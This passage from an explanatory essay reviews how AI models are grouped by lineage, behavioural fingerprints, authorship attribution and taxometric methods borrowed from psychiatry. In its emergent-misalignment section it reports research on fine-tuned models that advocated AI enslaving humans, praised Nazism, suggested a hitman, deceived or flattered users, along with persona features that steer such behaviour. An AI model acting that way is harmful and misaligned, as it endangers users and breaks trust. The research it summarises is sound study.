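which is 0.44 for the first prompt alone. It is zero for identical behaviour and has no upper limit. Geneticists use the logarithm because, if mutations build up at a steady rate, it makes distance proportional to the time since two populations separated. Training has no steady rate, so for AI models the distance measures only how differently they behave.

Repeated tries matter because chance can make similar models look different. If every prompt had two equally likely completions and two copies of one model tried each prompt once, they would match half the time and have a similarity of about 0.5. With 32 tries per prompt, their similarity would be about 0.97. Yax and colleagues chose 128 prompts with 32 tries each, or 4,096 short queries per model. This takes roughly a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

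### Building the tree

The last step turns the table of distances into a tree. Joining the closest pair first can produce the wrong tree when some models have changed more than others. Suppose Oak-1 and Oak-2 descend from one base model, and Elm-1 and Elm-2 from another. Oak-2 and Elm-2 have had much more extra training than the other two.

| | Oak-1 | Oak-2 | Elm-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak-2 | 5 | | |
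| Elm-1 | 3 | 6 | |
| Elm-2 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

Oak-1 and Elm-1 are the most similar pair, although they are unrelated, and both have changed little. Classifying by similarity fails in the same way for crocodiles and lizards, which look alike even though crocodiles are more closely related to birds.

PhyloLM uses neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics that allows for unequal change. For n models, it calculates

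Q(i, j) = (n − 2) · d(i, j) − Rᵢ − Rⱼ,

where d(i, j) is the distance between models i and j, and Rᵢ is the sum of model i's distances to all the others. It then joins the pair with the lowest Q. Here R is 14 for Oak-1 and Elm-1 and 20 for Oak-2 and Elm-2. For the two Oaks, Q is 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24. It is also −24 for the two Elms, and −22 for every other pair, so the method joins each model to its real relative. With more models, it replaces the joined pair with a branching point, recalculates the distances and repeats.

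Yax and colleagues applied this to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. They first checked it on nine Mistral-family models whose relationships the developers had disclosed. Five of these had no descendants in the set, and the tree for those five matched the true one. With coding prompts instead of maths prompts, the branches were still right but the root was in the wrong place.

In the larger tree, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters, and the Llama cluster was subdivided by version and size. Models from the Falcon, OPT, Pythia and GPT-3 series were mixed together. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, which may explain why they were close.

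The closed models were harder to place because only 14 of the 45 could be used to continue raw text. The rest were available only through chat interfaces, which add hidden text to the prompt, so Yax and colleagues drew a separate tree for them. That tree put Google's PaLM and Gemini models on one branch and Claude on its own. Neighbour joining also cannot show one model as the ancestor of another, because it treats all ancestors as extinct and places every model at the tip of a branch. Mistral 7B, for example, appears beside several models descended from it, as if it were their cousin.

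Yax and colleagues also tested whether the similarities could predict scores on six benchmarks. They left out one family of open models at a time, fitted a statistical model to the others and predicted the missing family's scores. The predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.68 on average and explained about 48% of the variance, so four-character completions do contain information about ability. But this isn't evidence that ancestry itself predicts ability, because large models score higher and may also complete text like other large models.

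### Newer trees

PhyloLM's default limit of five tokens per response is too short for many current models, which reason at length before they answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reran the method on 30 recent models and had to drop this limit because the reasoning models returned no visible text within it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that PhyloLM's tree also has no direction, so it can't show which of two related models came first. A method called MoTHer can recover the direction, but it needs access to the models' weights.

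*LLM DNA* compares whole answers instead of four characters. It collects each model's answers to 600 benchmark questions and converts them into lists of numbers with an embedding model, a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A random projection then compresses each model's numbers into a shorter list while roughly preserving the distances between models.

The test used 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face documents as related and 83 random pairs. *LLM DNA* classified 92% to 93% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 74% for PhyloLM. Guessing that two models are related if the same organisation published them was right only 59% of the time and found a third of the documented related pairs, so a developer's name is a poor guide to lineage among open models. The test was fairly easy because two random models usually have little in common. Each run also had only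 about 33 test pairs, so the exact figures are less reliable than the lead over PhyloLM.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used even less text than PhyloLM, asking 165 models for one-word answers in four languages, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a number in English, Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

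A model's nearest neighbour in these answers came from the same documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But when Bruckner cut the tree into 19 groups, one for each family label, the groups hardly matched the families, with an agreement of 0.023 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One label was a catch-all for 17 models from unrelated developers, which accounts for some of the mismatch. Even so, models can resemble their closest relatives without forming separate groups. For example, each model in a long chain could be most like its neighbours, with no gap at which to divide the chain.

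Bruckner also found that the same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. In ten of 34 comparisons, two companies' copies of the same model differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. The companies might have compressed the model or updated it at different times. A behavioural family may therefore have to list each model's hosting company as well as its name.

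### Recognising a model from its text

Other researchers have asked whether a program can tell which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers. Four sizes of Qwen 2.5 were much harder to tell apart, with an accuracy of 59.8% compared with 25% by chance.

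Much of what distinguishes the models is their choice of words. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that a classifier still identified the five chat models with 88.9% accuracy after the researchers shuffled the words of each answer, and with 73.1% accuracy when it saw only formatting such as headings and bullet points. It also describes LLMmap, a program that identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from their replies to eight specially designed queries.

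In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of sign helps identify a model. They used eight models from different families, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Signs used | Original answers | Reworded, with formatting and punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | 52% | 23% |
| Grammar and vocabulary patterns | 61% | 42% |
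| Exact words and letter sequences | 80% | 54% |
| Overall meaning | 66% | 42% |

Some of these habits have no purpose. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that randomness in training can give models recognisable habits even when they are trained on identical data.

High accuracy in these tests doesn't show that models form families. A classifier can recognise a model if its answers differ less from one another than from other models' answers. A hundred models spaced evenly along a scale could meet that condition without forming families.

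Testing whether one model's habits identify its successors is more informative. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a program called ATLAS on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. ATLAS learns how likely each series is to produce a given text and picks the series with the highest likelihood. It was right 99.7% of the time for the versions and topics it had learned from, 98.0% for new topics, 84.3% for later versions and 74.3% for later versions on new topics. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each series therefore has a style that lasts through several releases but gradually fades.

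### Differences in character

Recognisable style would matter more to buyers if it came with differences in behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in situations where two reasonable values conflict. They were studying model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

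They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. A Claude model then rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

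Zhang and colleagues also had Claude list the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others did, and sorted them into 26 categories. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's for efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok for emotional depth and critical thinking. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models did not divide clearly by developer, although some expressed them 4.5 times as often as others.

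This is evidence that developers' models differ in conduct as well as in style, but it has several weaknesses. The comparison of values used only requests on which the models disagreed strongly, so the differences look larger than they would in ordinary use. Google and xAI had only one model each, so the developer's traits can't be separated from the model's. Claude did most of the judging, using values drawn from its own conversations. Models from the same developer also disagreed a lot. Zhang and colleagues kept about 21,000 requests that divided the five Claude models and 26,000 that divided OpenAI's five.

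Qiao and colleagues cite an earlier preprint, *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), that profiles models' thinking and their tendencies relevant to safety. It was submitted to a venue that required an AI system as the primary author, so its findings need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### How the choice of signs decides the groups

With their original two accuracy columns and two conduct columns, the four invented models A to D pair up by conduct, A with C and B with D. The groups change if a researcher adds enough accuracy tests with the same 20-point gap. With k accuracy columns in total, the squared distances from A are

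A to C: 400k + 8

A to B: 4,625.

With eleven accuracy columns, A is still closer to C (a distance of 4,408) than to B (4,625). With twelve, the distance to C rises to 4,808, so A is closer to B. The models closest to C and D also change, so the groups become A with B and C with D. This happens even though the models are the same and the ten extra tests add no information about how they differ.

Standardising the columns puts the four models in a near-perfect square, so one extra column can determine how they are grouped. Adding another accuracy test pairs A with B, and adding another conduct measure that repeats the existing pattern pairs A with C. A researcher who uses every available test will therefore tend to get groups based on whatever people have tested most. Giving capability and conduct equal total weight avoids this, but that weighting is also a choice, and someone has to decide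 which tests measure capability and which measure conduct.

Real models can also change groups in this way. The gambling experiment by Ge and colleagues split the models of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google between two groups. Sun and colleagues' classifier easily distinguished those three developers' models by the wording of their answers. The first grouping would help someone choose a model for financial decisions, while the second would help someone trace the source of an essay.

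The rule for comparing models' answers affects which models appear related, even when the answers stay the same. Qiao and colleagues tried three rules on 32 models. The simplest takes the distance between two models' answers to each prompt and averages it over 10,000 prompts. By this rule, 21 of the 32 models had a nearest neighbour from the same series. The number fell to 17 when the researchers summarised the differences along a single dimension, and to 14 when they compared only the internal pattern of each model's answers, such as which prompts get similar replies. About five models would match if neighbours were random, so the family signal is real under every rule, but its strength varies a lot. Changing the embedding model mattered much less, giving 19 to 22 matches under the simplest rule.

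The choice of prompts may also matter less than the choice of sign. *LLM DNA* calculated the distances between models twice, using two sets of questions with nothing in common, and the results correlated at 0.78. It still identified 95% of related and unrelated pairs correctly when the prompts were strings of random words. This is good evidence that the relationships it found aren't just a product of the questions chosen. But both calculations compared the meaning of the models' answers, so they don't show that other signs, such as guessing or flattery, would produce the same groups.

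### Traits that spread sideways

A family tree assumes that models inherit their traits from ancestors. This assumption fails when developers train one model on another's outputs, just as it fails when bacteria pass genes to unrelated neighbours. Suppose the developer of Elm-2 trains it further on answers from Oak-2, and the distance between the two models falls from 9 to 5 while the other distances stay the same. Q is now −22 for Oak-2 with Elm-2 and for Oak-1 with Elm-1, and −20 for the two Oaks and for the two Elms. Neighbour joining therefore pairs Oak-2 with Elm-2, although they started from different weights.

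You can test whether a set of distances fits a tree. Any four models can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each division gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a perfect tree, the two largest sums are equal. The original Oak and Elm distances pass this test, with sums of 10, 12 and 12, but the distances after the extra training fail it, with sums of 10, 8 and 12.

Qiao and colleagues found that their 32 models came close to passing, with departures averaging 1.5% of the largest distance and a maximum of 12% to 16%. But the largest distance involves GPT-2, a 2019 model unlike all the others, so dividing by it makes departures among modern models look small. Distances that are all roughly equal would also pass, even if the models had no common descent.

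The clearest evidence of sideways transfer comes from models whose teachers are known. Ko and colleagues applied ATLAS to publicly available models trained on another model's outputs. ATLAS identified the right teacher every time, even when students of the same teacher had different base models. But students still differ from their teachers enough that Modarres and colleagues could tell them apart with 75% to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

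The evidence for commercial models is less direct. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the developer behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right at least about 98% of the time for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, even the best model was right only 35% of the time.

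Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. The three detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of training on Claude's outputs. According to a US government advisory, Alibaba did the same with GPT-5, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

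A simpler possible explanation is that a detector names a famous developer when it doesn't recognise a model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues think this accounts for most of the texts by open models that the detectors wrongly attributed to Claude, because the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits in them. The exceptions were texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in which all three detectors noted Claude's dry wit and one noted its spaces around dashes. These traits were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot, so the change in style with K3 seems real. A separate statistical analysis of the writing found the same shift.

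Conversely, further training can remove the signs of descent. Bruckner found that a version of Llama 3.3 from the chipmaker Nvidia gave one-word answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any other Llama. A tree based on those answers would put the Nvidia model in the wrong lineage.

### Likeness without descent or copying

Models can also grow alike because their developers want the same things. Qiao and colleagues prove a limit on how different two models can be. If each model learns from some target, meaning the answers its training rewards, then

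average difference in behaviour ≤ η + √(κ₁ε₁/2) + √(κ₂ε₂/2).

The difference on a prompt is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. η is the same measure applied to the two targets, and each ε measures how far a model falls short of its own target. Each κ allows for prompts that are more common in use than in training. If two developers have identical targets, and both models have ε = 0.02 and κ = 1, the average difference can't exceed 0.1 + 0.1, or 20 percentage points. Architecture and ancestry don't appear in the formula. Nobody has measured these quantities for real models, so the theorem shows only that common aims could make unrelated models alike.

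The newer of the 32 models were closer to other developers' models than the older ones were. One of the rules paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3.7 Max, and GPT-5.2 with a Claude Opus model. Copying or common aims might explain some of this, but so does improved accuracy. The 10,000 prompts came from benchmarks on which most questions have a right answer, so models will give more similar answers as they get more of them right. GPT-2 also makes the trend look steeper, because it is the oldest model and the least like the others.

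Shared arbitrary habits are better evidence of copying than shared useful ones. Two developers could easily train their models to give correct answers or to admit gaps in the evidence, but they have little reason to independently choose spaces around dashes. Two models might also share an arbitrary habit because both developers used web pages that already contained a lot of AI-written text, so the habit doesn't prove that one developer trained directly on the output of the other's model.

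In the news articles that Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected, the detectors associated Gemini with invented sources and quotes, and GPT with pointing out gaps in the evidence instead of filling them. A buyer would care about these differences, so it matters whether they appear alongside differences in style. A model trained on GPT's answers might pick up this restraint along with GPT's short, aphoristic sentences, or it might pick up only the sentence style. Recognising GPT's style in a new model is therefore a reason to test how often the model invents quotes, but not a substitute for testing it.

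## Distinct types or continuous differences

A clustering algorithm will divide any set of models into groups, even if they don't form distinct types. Suppose 100 models have guessing rates of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. An algorithm set to find two groups will split the list in the middle, giving groups with average rates of 24.5% and 74.5%. These could be mistaken for a cautious type and a reckless type, even though the model at 49% is grouped with the one at 0% rather than the one at 50%.

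Psychologists have the same problem when they ask whether a mental disorder is a distinct condition or the far end of a trait that everyone has to some degree. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) point out that clustering imposes categories instead of testing for them. Some clustering methods can return a single group, but simulations with realistic data suggest that common methods find too many groups.

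### Latent classes and latent dimensions

A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly. A latent class model assumes that each AI model belongs to one of a few types, and that its signs depend only on its type and on chance. The probability of a set of signs x₁ to x_J is then

P(x₁, ..., x_J) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ P(xⱼ | k),

where πₖ is the share of models in type k. A latent dimension model gives each AI model a position on a continuous scale instead, as factor analysis does.

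Both kinds of model explain why signs go together. Suppose a share p of models is reckless and the rest are cautious. Let T be 1 for a reckless model and 0 for a cautious one, and let two signs be

x = a + d₁T + u

y = b + d₂T + v.

The differences between the types' averages are d₁ and d₂, while u and v are unrelated noise. Within either type, T is constant, so x and y are unrelated. In the whole population they have a covariance (an unstandardised correlation) of d₁d₂ times the variance of T:

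cov(x, y) = p(1 − p)d₁d₂.

If both differences are 2, the covariance is 1.0 when half the models are reckless and 0.36 when a tenth are.

Correlations alone can't show whether models fall into two types or vary along one dimension. The two-type covariance above is the product of √(p(1 − p))d₁ and √(p(1 − p))d₂, with one term for each sign, and a single continuous factor predicts exactly the same pattern. The general factor in benchmark scores could therefore reflect either a weak type and a strong type or a continuous scale.

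### Looking for a peak

The American psychologist Paul Meehl developed a method called taxometrics to test for a "taxon", meaning a real type. In one version, the researcher sorts the cases by one sign, cuts them into slices, and calculates the covariance of two other signs within each slice. If there are two types, the slices at either end contain mostly one type and have a covariance near zero. The covariance is highest in the slice where the two types are equally common.

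The table shows an invented example with three signs of recklessness. In the first case, half the models are cautious, with an average score of 0 on each sign, and half are reckless, with an average of 2. The standard deviation within each type is 1. In the second case, a model's score on each sign is its position on a continuous scale plus noise. The position and the noise each have a variance of 1.

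| Third sign | Share of reckless type | Covariance with two types | Covariance with a continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.50 |

In both cases, every pair of signs has a correlation of 0.5 over the whole population, and the difference appears only within the slices. On the continuum, knowing the third sign narrows down a model's position by the same amount everywhere, so the curve is flat.

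A rare type is harder to detect. If only 10% of the models were reckless, the peak would still be 1.0, but it would move to about 2.1 on the third sign, and only about 8% of the models would lie within half a unit of that position.

Researchers usually combine several procedures. One sorts the cases by one sign, cuts the list at successive points, and plots the difference between the averages of another sign above and below the cut. An arch suggests types, as *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential* explains. Real curves are often ambiguous, so since 2007 researchers have also simulated data with types and data with a continuum, both matched to the real sample. If the real curve is at a distance C from the curve for types and D from the curve for a continuum, the comparison curve fit index is

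CCFI = D / (C + D).

Values above 0.55 favour types, values below 0.45 favour a continuum, and values in between are ambiguous.

### What psychiatry found

Meehl developed taxometrics to test his idea that a distinct type of person is vulnerable to schizophrenia. Other researchers then applied it to depression, anxiety, personality and many other topics. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles, with 533,377 participants. The original researchers had reported types in 38.9% of the findings. After allowing for weaknesses in the methods, Haslam and colleagues estimated that the true figure was 14%.

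*Dimensions over categories*, a later meta-analysis by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, covered 317 findings that used the fit index. A continuum fit better in 76% of them, types fit better in 17%, and the rest were ambiguous. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely to form types than ordinary personality differences were.

Findings that didn't use the index favoured types 58% of the time, so the way researchers read the curves probably produced many of the early types. For traits linked to schizophrenia, Meehl's own example, 29 of the 33 findings that didn't use the index supported a type, compared with only one of the 11 that used it.

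A few candidates survived, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder. The evidence for most of them is a single replication.

The choice of sample can also create a false type. Toffalini and colleagues simulated a continuous trait and gave a diagnosis to the top 1% of people. They then merged 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 separately recruited people who had the diagnosis. Over 1,000 simulations, the median fit index was 0.88, which strongly supported a type that did not exist. With a single sample of 2,000 from the general population, it was 0.47. A clustering method also produced a false type from the merged samples.

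This probably affects the evidence on autism. In the studies Toffalini and colleagues reviewed, 20 of 31 analyses with evident or suspected merging supported types, compared with 8 of 54 without it. All the studies of whether autism itself is a type had some degree of merging.

Collections of AI models often leave out intermediate models, which can make continuous differences look like distinct types. For example, a researcher who combined the latest commercial models with small open models from 2023 would probably find two types, because most of the models in between would be missing.

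### Diagnosis by counting symptoms

Psychiatrists often diagnose a disorder by counting symptoms. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists nine symptoms of borderline personality disorder and requires any five. These criteria are polythetic, meaning that no single symptom is necessary. They let doctors recognise a condition that varies from patient to patient, but 256 combinations of symptoms meet the criteria, and two patients may have only one symptom in common. Obsessive-compulsive personality disorder requires four of eight symptoms, so two patients with that diagnosis may share none.

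The same could happen with a list of eight signs of a "reckless" AI model. If four signs were enough to put a model in the group, one member might guess, flatter, invent references and ignore instructions, while another had only the other four faults. A buyer who knew only that a model was in the group could not confidently predict any particular fault. The rule works better if the signs tend strongly to occur together, because most members then have most of them.

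If a disorder is continuous, a yes-or-no diagnosis also discards information. A cutoff of five symptoms, for example, separates a patient with four symptoms from one with five but groups patients with five and nine together. Taxometric research, along with genetic and other evidence, has strengthened the case for measuring severity instead. DSM-5 includes a dimensional approach to personality disorders, and HiTOP, a newer system, uses dimensions throughout.

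Doctors still use diagnoses because they have to decide whom to treat. Toffalini and colleagues consider a practical threshold reasonable even where no natural boundary exists. Similarly, a hospital could reject any AI model that guesses more than 10% of the time without believing that such models are a separate type.

### Emergent misalignment

The best AI example of many faults appearing together comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaws. As expected, the model went on to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman.

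Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". They asked eight open-ended questions many times and had another AI model score each answer for harmfulness and coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and near zero for weaker models.

These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance.

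In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even without examples to copy.

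### Persona features

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning, then tested the ones that had increased most by steering:

h′ = h + αw

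Here h is the model's internal activity at some layer, w is the direction of the feature, and α sets how strongly the researchers add it. A negative α suppresses the feature.

One feature, the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens other features, and that strengthening some of them can restore good behaviour.

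Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. Steering a single feature in one model raised the rate to 62%, while steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

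Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before the bad training begins. Nadaf had one Qwen model read identical answers under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity as a set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the recorded directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is strong evidence that the directions are a cause of misalignment in that model, although removing them also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour.

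### A type, a dimension or a cluster

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how closely the faults go together. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and tested each for eight faults, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. If a fault's rate rose from r to r′, they recorded the change as

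Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

After adjustment for differences between the datasets, the first principal component explained 77.5% of the variance in these changes, and all eight faults had positive weights. The effective dimensionality was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the researchers shuffled the data. The fine-tuned models therefore differed mostly in how much they changed overall. Deception dominated the second component, which explained another 9.8%.

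Models with the same misalignment rate can still differ considerably in their faults. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one fault. In a typical pair, the largest difference was 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce.

These results show that the faults occur together, but either two distinct types or a continuum could produce a dominant first component. Evidence about intermediate cases is more useful for distinguishing the two, and most of it favours a continuum. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that misalignment usually rises gradually as a model gets better at reproducing its bad training data. In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment rose with the strength of the added persona.

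Betley and colleagues report that, when Wang's team mixed secure and insecure code, emergent misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the examples were insecure. This suggests a threshold, but it doesn't imply a gap between two types, because the effect may grow smoothly above that threshold.

A smooth rise in the rate of misaligned answers could also come from a model switching between distinct behaviours. A model that is misaligned 20% of the time might be slightly worse in every answer, or it might adopt a harmful persona in one answer out of five. Some of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues trained referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning, which fits the second possibility. If models do switch in this way, the distinct types would be types of answer, and models would differ continuously in how often they gave each one.

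The cluster probably has more than one mechanism. The three strongest features that Vetter and colleagues found in one Gemma model led to different kinds of misalignment, from dreams of world domination to rigid rules about gender. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that models trained on bad advice have similar internal directions for misalignment, but these have little in common with the directions in models trained on insecure code. Removing a model's own direction reduced its misalignment, while removing the direction found in a version of the same model trained on insecure code increased it.

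*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced part of the misalignment to a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. Restoring five heads to their original behaviour cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in a model trained on bad financial advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in one trained on bad medical advice.

Emergent misalignment can also be a temporary state. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight bad answers in the prompt without any fine-tuning. When they presented these as demonstrations, 32% to 34% of the new answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% when they presented the same text as documents. Wang and colleagues reversed fine-tuned misalignment with about 200 good examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such reversals may be partly an artefact, because most of the rapid recovery in its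 experiments came from differences in the length of the training answers.

Misalignment is best described as a homeostatic property cluster, a set of faults that tend to occur together because they share underlying mechanisms. These mechanisms are partly known, and the cluster varies continuously in strength. If a model has learned to give bad financial advice, that is a good reason to test it for deception, but it is far from enough to show that misaligned models are a separate type.

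### Testing a population of models

No one appears to have published a taxometric test on a population of AI models. The 104 fine-tuned models come closest to a suitable dataset, but they are versions of only eight originals, and the researchers chose how to alter them. Adding the study's well-behaved control models would make the dataset less suitable, in the same way that merging patients with the general public would.

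Data on released models show that they differ widely, but not whether there are gaps that would separate them into types. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied AI agents doing business by email and found that 3.5% to 38.1% of messages were misaligned, depending on the model. The standard deviation among models from the same developer averaged 10 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the developers' averages was 2 points. Averages vary less than individual models anyway, but the developer was clearly a poor guide to how often a model's messages were misaligned.

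A proper test would need several signs that differ sharply between the supposed types. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* uses a minimum gap of 1.25 standard deviations. The signs should also be nearly uncorrelated within each type, so researchers would have to control for release date and general ability, which affect many behaviours at once.

Testing whether AI models fall into distinct types would require a large sample. The median sample size in the psychological research was 964.5 people, and Toffalini and colleagues are wary of studies in which the possible type has fewer than 60 members. If a type made up 10% of AI models, the sample would need 600 models to include 60 of that type.

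Even two equally common types would be hard to detect with the samples researchers have now. Bruckner's study of one-word answers covered 165 models, enough for ten slices of about 16. In the invented example above, the covariance in the middle slice would be 1.0 with two types and 0.5 with a continuum, but the standard error with 16 models would be about 0.4. With 1,000 models, or 100 per slice, it would fall to about 0.17.

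Public repositories contain far more than 1,000 models, but most are not independent. For example, 500 variants of a cautious model and 500 variants of a reckless one would produce a clear peak, but researchers could infer little from it about other models. They would need to choose a few models from each lineage, and there may not yet be enough lineages.

Experiments could get around the shortage, because developers can alter a model gradually, which psychiatrists can't do with people. Researchers could train 50 copies of one model, raising the share of bad examples from 0% to 100% in even steps, then measure several faults in each copy. If all the faults increased sharply at the same share and no copy scored in between, that would be good evidence of two types in that model. A steady rise would favour a continuum. Repeating the experiment with unrelated models would show whether the result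 applied more widely.

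## What scores, profiles and families each predict

A description of AI models can be useful if it predicts something beyond the data used to build it, whether or not the models fall into natural types. People want to predict different things. A buyer may want to know whether a model will succeed at tasks it hasn't been tested on, or how it will respond to questions it can't answer correctly. A company that uses one model to check another needs to know whether the two will make the same mistakes. A regulator has to decide which models need closer supervision, preferably before their release.

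A headline score predicts fairly well which of two models will do better on a new ability test. It predicts conduct poorly, and it can't show whether two models make the same mistakes. Profiles predict conduct better, but mainly when they include a measurement of the behaviour being predicted. Family labels have been the weakest predictor of the three so far.

### Rating questions and models on the same scales

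DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a maths competition. Someone who knew only that score would have to give R1 a 79.8% chance of solving any new maths problem, whether it was easy or very hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates every question by what it requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature* under the same title.

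ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The last two are for things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. "Atypicality" is how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. "Volume" is how much work the question takes. A separate measure, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess.

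Each scale runs from 0 (the question doesn't need this ability) to 5 or more. Zhou and colleagues set the levels so that a group of 10ˡ people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level *l* question. A level 2 question therefore needs about 100 people and a level 4 question about 10,000. The same question can have different levels on different scales. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. That question might be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

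A language model applied the written rules for each scale to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones and found that they agreed well. They then gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

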